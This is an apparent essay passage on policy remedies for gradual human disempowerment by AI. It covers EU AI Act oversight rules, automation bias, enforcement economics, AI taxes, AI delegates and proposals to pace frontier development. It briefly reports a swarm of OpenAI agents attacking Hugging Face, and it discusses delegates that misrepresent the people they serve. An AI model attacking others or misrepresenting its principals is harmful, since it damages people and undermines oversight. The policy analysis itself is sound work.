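People who organise could ask for laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, one of several remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The European Union has already passed such a law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who qualifies for welfare benefits. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some uses of systems that identify people by their faces or other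 physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules let the overseer say no, but they don't ensure that she can tell when she should. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly. When the researchers made it wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists were free to ignore the suggestions. The experiment was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, but it shows that the power to override a system can achieve little on its own.

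The legal scholar Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and he warned that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable.

Proper oversight also takes a lot of time. If the planning office receives 400 applications a month and a planner spends half an hour checking each recommendation, the checks take 200 hours, more than one full-time job. The office bought the software to save that kind of time. It can technically comply with an oversight rule by spending half a minute on each application, which takes less than three and a half hours in total.

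Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. For an organisation that cares only about money, obeying pays when

chance of being caught × fine > saving from evading the rule

If a company that skips legally required oversight checks has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €10 million, its expected penalty is €1 million. Skipping the checks to save €600,000 would lose the company money on average. If better AI doubles the saving to €1.2 million, skipping them becomes profitable, even though the law hasn't changed. Oversight rules therefore need stricter enforcement as AI improves.

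Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A planner who signs 400 recommendations a month could easily end up in that position, and the town would have someone to blame without having given anyone more control.

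A better rule would require tests of whether overseers catch planted mistakes, limit how many cases each overseer handles, and make the office keep enough skilled staff to work without the software. It would cost more than Article 14. Article 14 might not apply to the planning office anyway, since ranking building applications isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. That July, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There was a case for waiting, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. But offices keep buying software in the meantime, and at the invented rate of 3% a quarter, people's share of decisions would fall by about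 15% during a sixteen-month delay. The Act as passed in 2024 also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes their design, so a later start may leave more systems outside the rules.

### Limits on AI's property and powers

A government could also try to keep money and final decisions with people by forbidding AI systems to own assets, trade in certain markets or act alone in areas such as policing. Society would lose whatever AI would have done better than people, and a company could easily comply on paper by naming a human director who signs everything its AI recommends. Even if the ban on ownership worked, the profits would go to the people who own the machines, so it could protect humanity's total share of the economy without protecting most people's individual shares.

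Limits on autonomy work better when someone can check the result. An inspector can more easily find out whether a police force sent an officer to make an arrest than whether a director thought before signing.

Countries that adopt strict limits alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. An international agreement would reduce this problem, but each government would be tempted to let its own companies break it.

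### Taxing what AI earns

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates, partly to redistribute money and partly to subsidise human work in key sectors. Sending every resident a cheque would maintain people's incomes but make them depend more on the state. Paying towns to employ planners would also keep people there who can explain a decision or make it themselves. Such subsidies are worth having only if the planners do real work, since an office could take the money and give them nothing to do.

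The tax would make some useful AI more expensive, and companies would try to relabel their AI income to avoid it. An airline might use AI to set fares, schedule crews and answer customers, but nobody could say exactly how much of a ticket's price came from the AI. A tax on all profits avoids that problem, but it doesn't give companies a special reason to keep human workers. A government could also come to depend on the revenue, which would give it a reason not to restrict AI.

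### Stronger voting and AI delegates

Other remedies try to increase people's influence directly. Faster and more representative democratic processes could let residents object to a software change before the office has reorganized its work around it. A town might pick fifty residents by lottery every year, pay them for a week and let them question both the planners and the supplier. This costs money and takes time, and officials can avoid scrutiny by asking the panel only about minor matters. Giving voters more power also gives others more reason to manipulate them.

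Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other AI. A resident's delegate could read all 400 pages of objections and argue for her at the meeting. But delegates could misrepresent people, and mistakes that favour the same side are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose residents favour a library over a car park by 52% to 48%. If delegates misrepresent 5% of people on each side, the library still wins by 51.8% to 48.2%. If they make the same number of mistakes only among the library's supporters, the car park wins by 53% to 47%.

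A company that supplies most of a town's delegates would therefore have great power over the town, and a developer who wanted the car park would have reason to pay for that tilt. Residents could check their delegates by voting on a random sample of questions themselves and comparing the answers, but they would have to keep following local politics, which they bought a delegate to avoid. Delegates also don't restore the leverage people had when institutions needed their work.

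Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they say no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also think that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, because companies and states could still drift away from what people want. They call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human interests.

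### Slowing down to gain time

A stopgap is still valuable if people use the time it gains. For the invented public body, halving the loss from 6% to 3% a quarter would make the alarm come nine months before it was too late instead of nine months after. Slowing AI development is one way to try to gain time.

In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for government support for an international effort to develop ways to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing is milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

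Amodei took up the idea that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes three steps:

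- AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Most of that extra time would go into making AI models safer, which Kulveit and colleagues think isn't enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. Amodei does say the public would also have longer to decide how to use the technology. Anthropic had made a similar point in June. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, quotes the company as wanting an option to slow or pause so that both safety research and "societal structures" could keep up. But a two-year gap between models won't help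 the planning office if nobody there measures anything or trains a planner in that time. The office can also keep handing over tasks to the model it already has.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about AI that speeds up research inside the companies. It might protect the planning office more than slower research would, because the office can't hand work to software it can't buy. But it would also widen the gap between what AI companies can do and what the governments overseeing them can do.

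The main argument against slowing down is that people would lose the benefits of AI or wait longer for them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people could die because of even a one-year delay. Anyone who supports pacing has to believe that the risk it removes outweighs this loss, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

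The other difficulty is that rivals may not slow down. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. But the restrictions give China a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", while President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The leading companies also have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the June blog post, a company with billions in revenue would keep collecting it while its competitors paused.

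These motives are a good reason not to let the companies set the terms, though they don't make the proposal wrong. Amodei himself wants legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause impractical and undesirable.

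By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that AI companies haven't given the evaluators full employee access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. Another problem with a speed limit is that nobody yet knows how to measure the speed.

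That measurement could include a count of how many decisions people make and how many AI makes. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could keep this count for its research, and a law could then set a minimum share of research decisions that people must make. That would protect human control inside AI companies, but those evaluators can't see how many decisions a town hands over to AI, so someone would have to keep the same count in the town's planning office.
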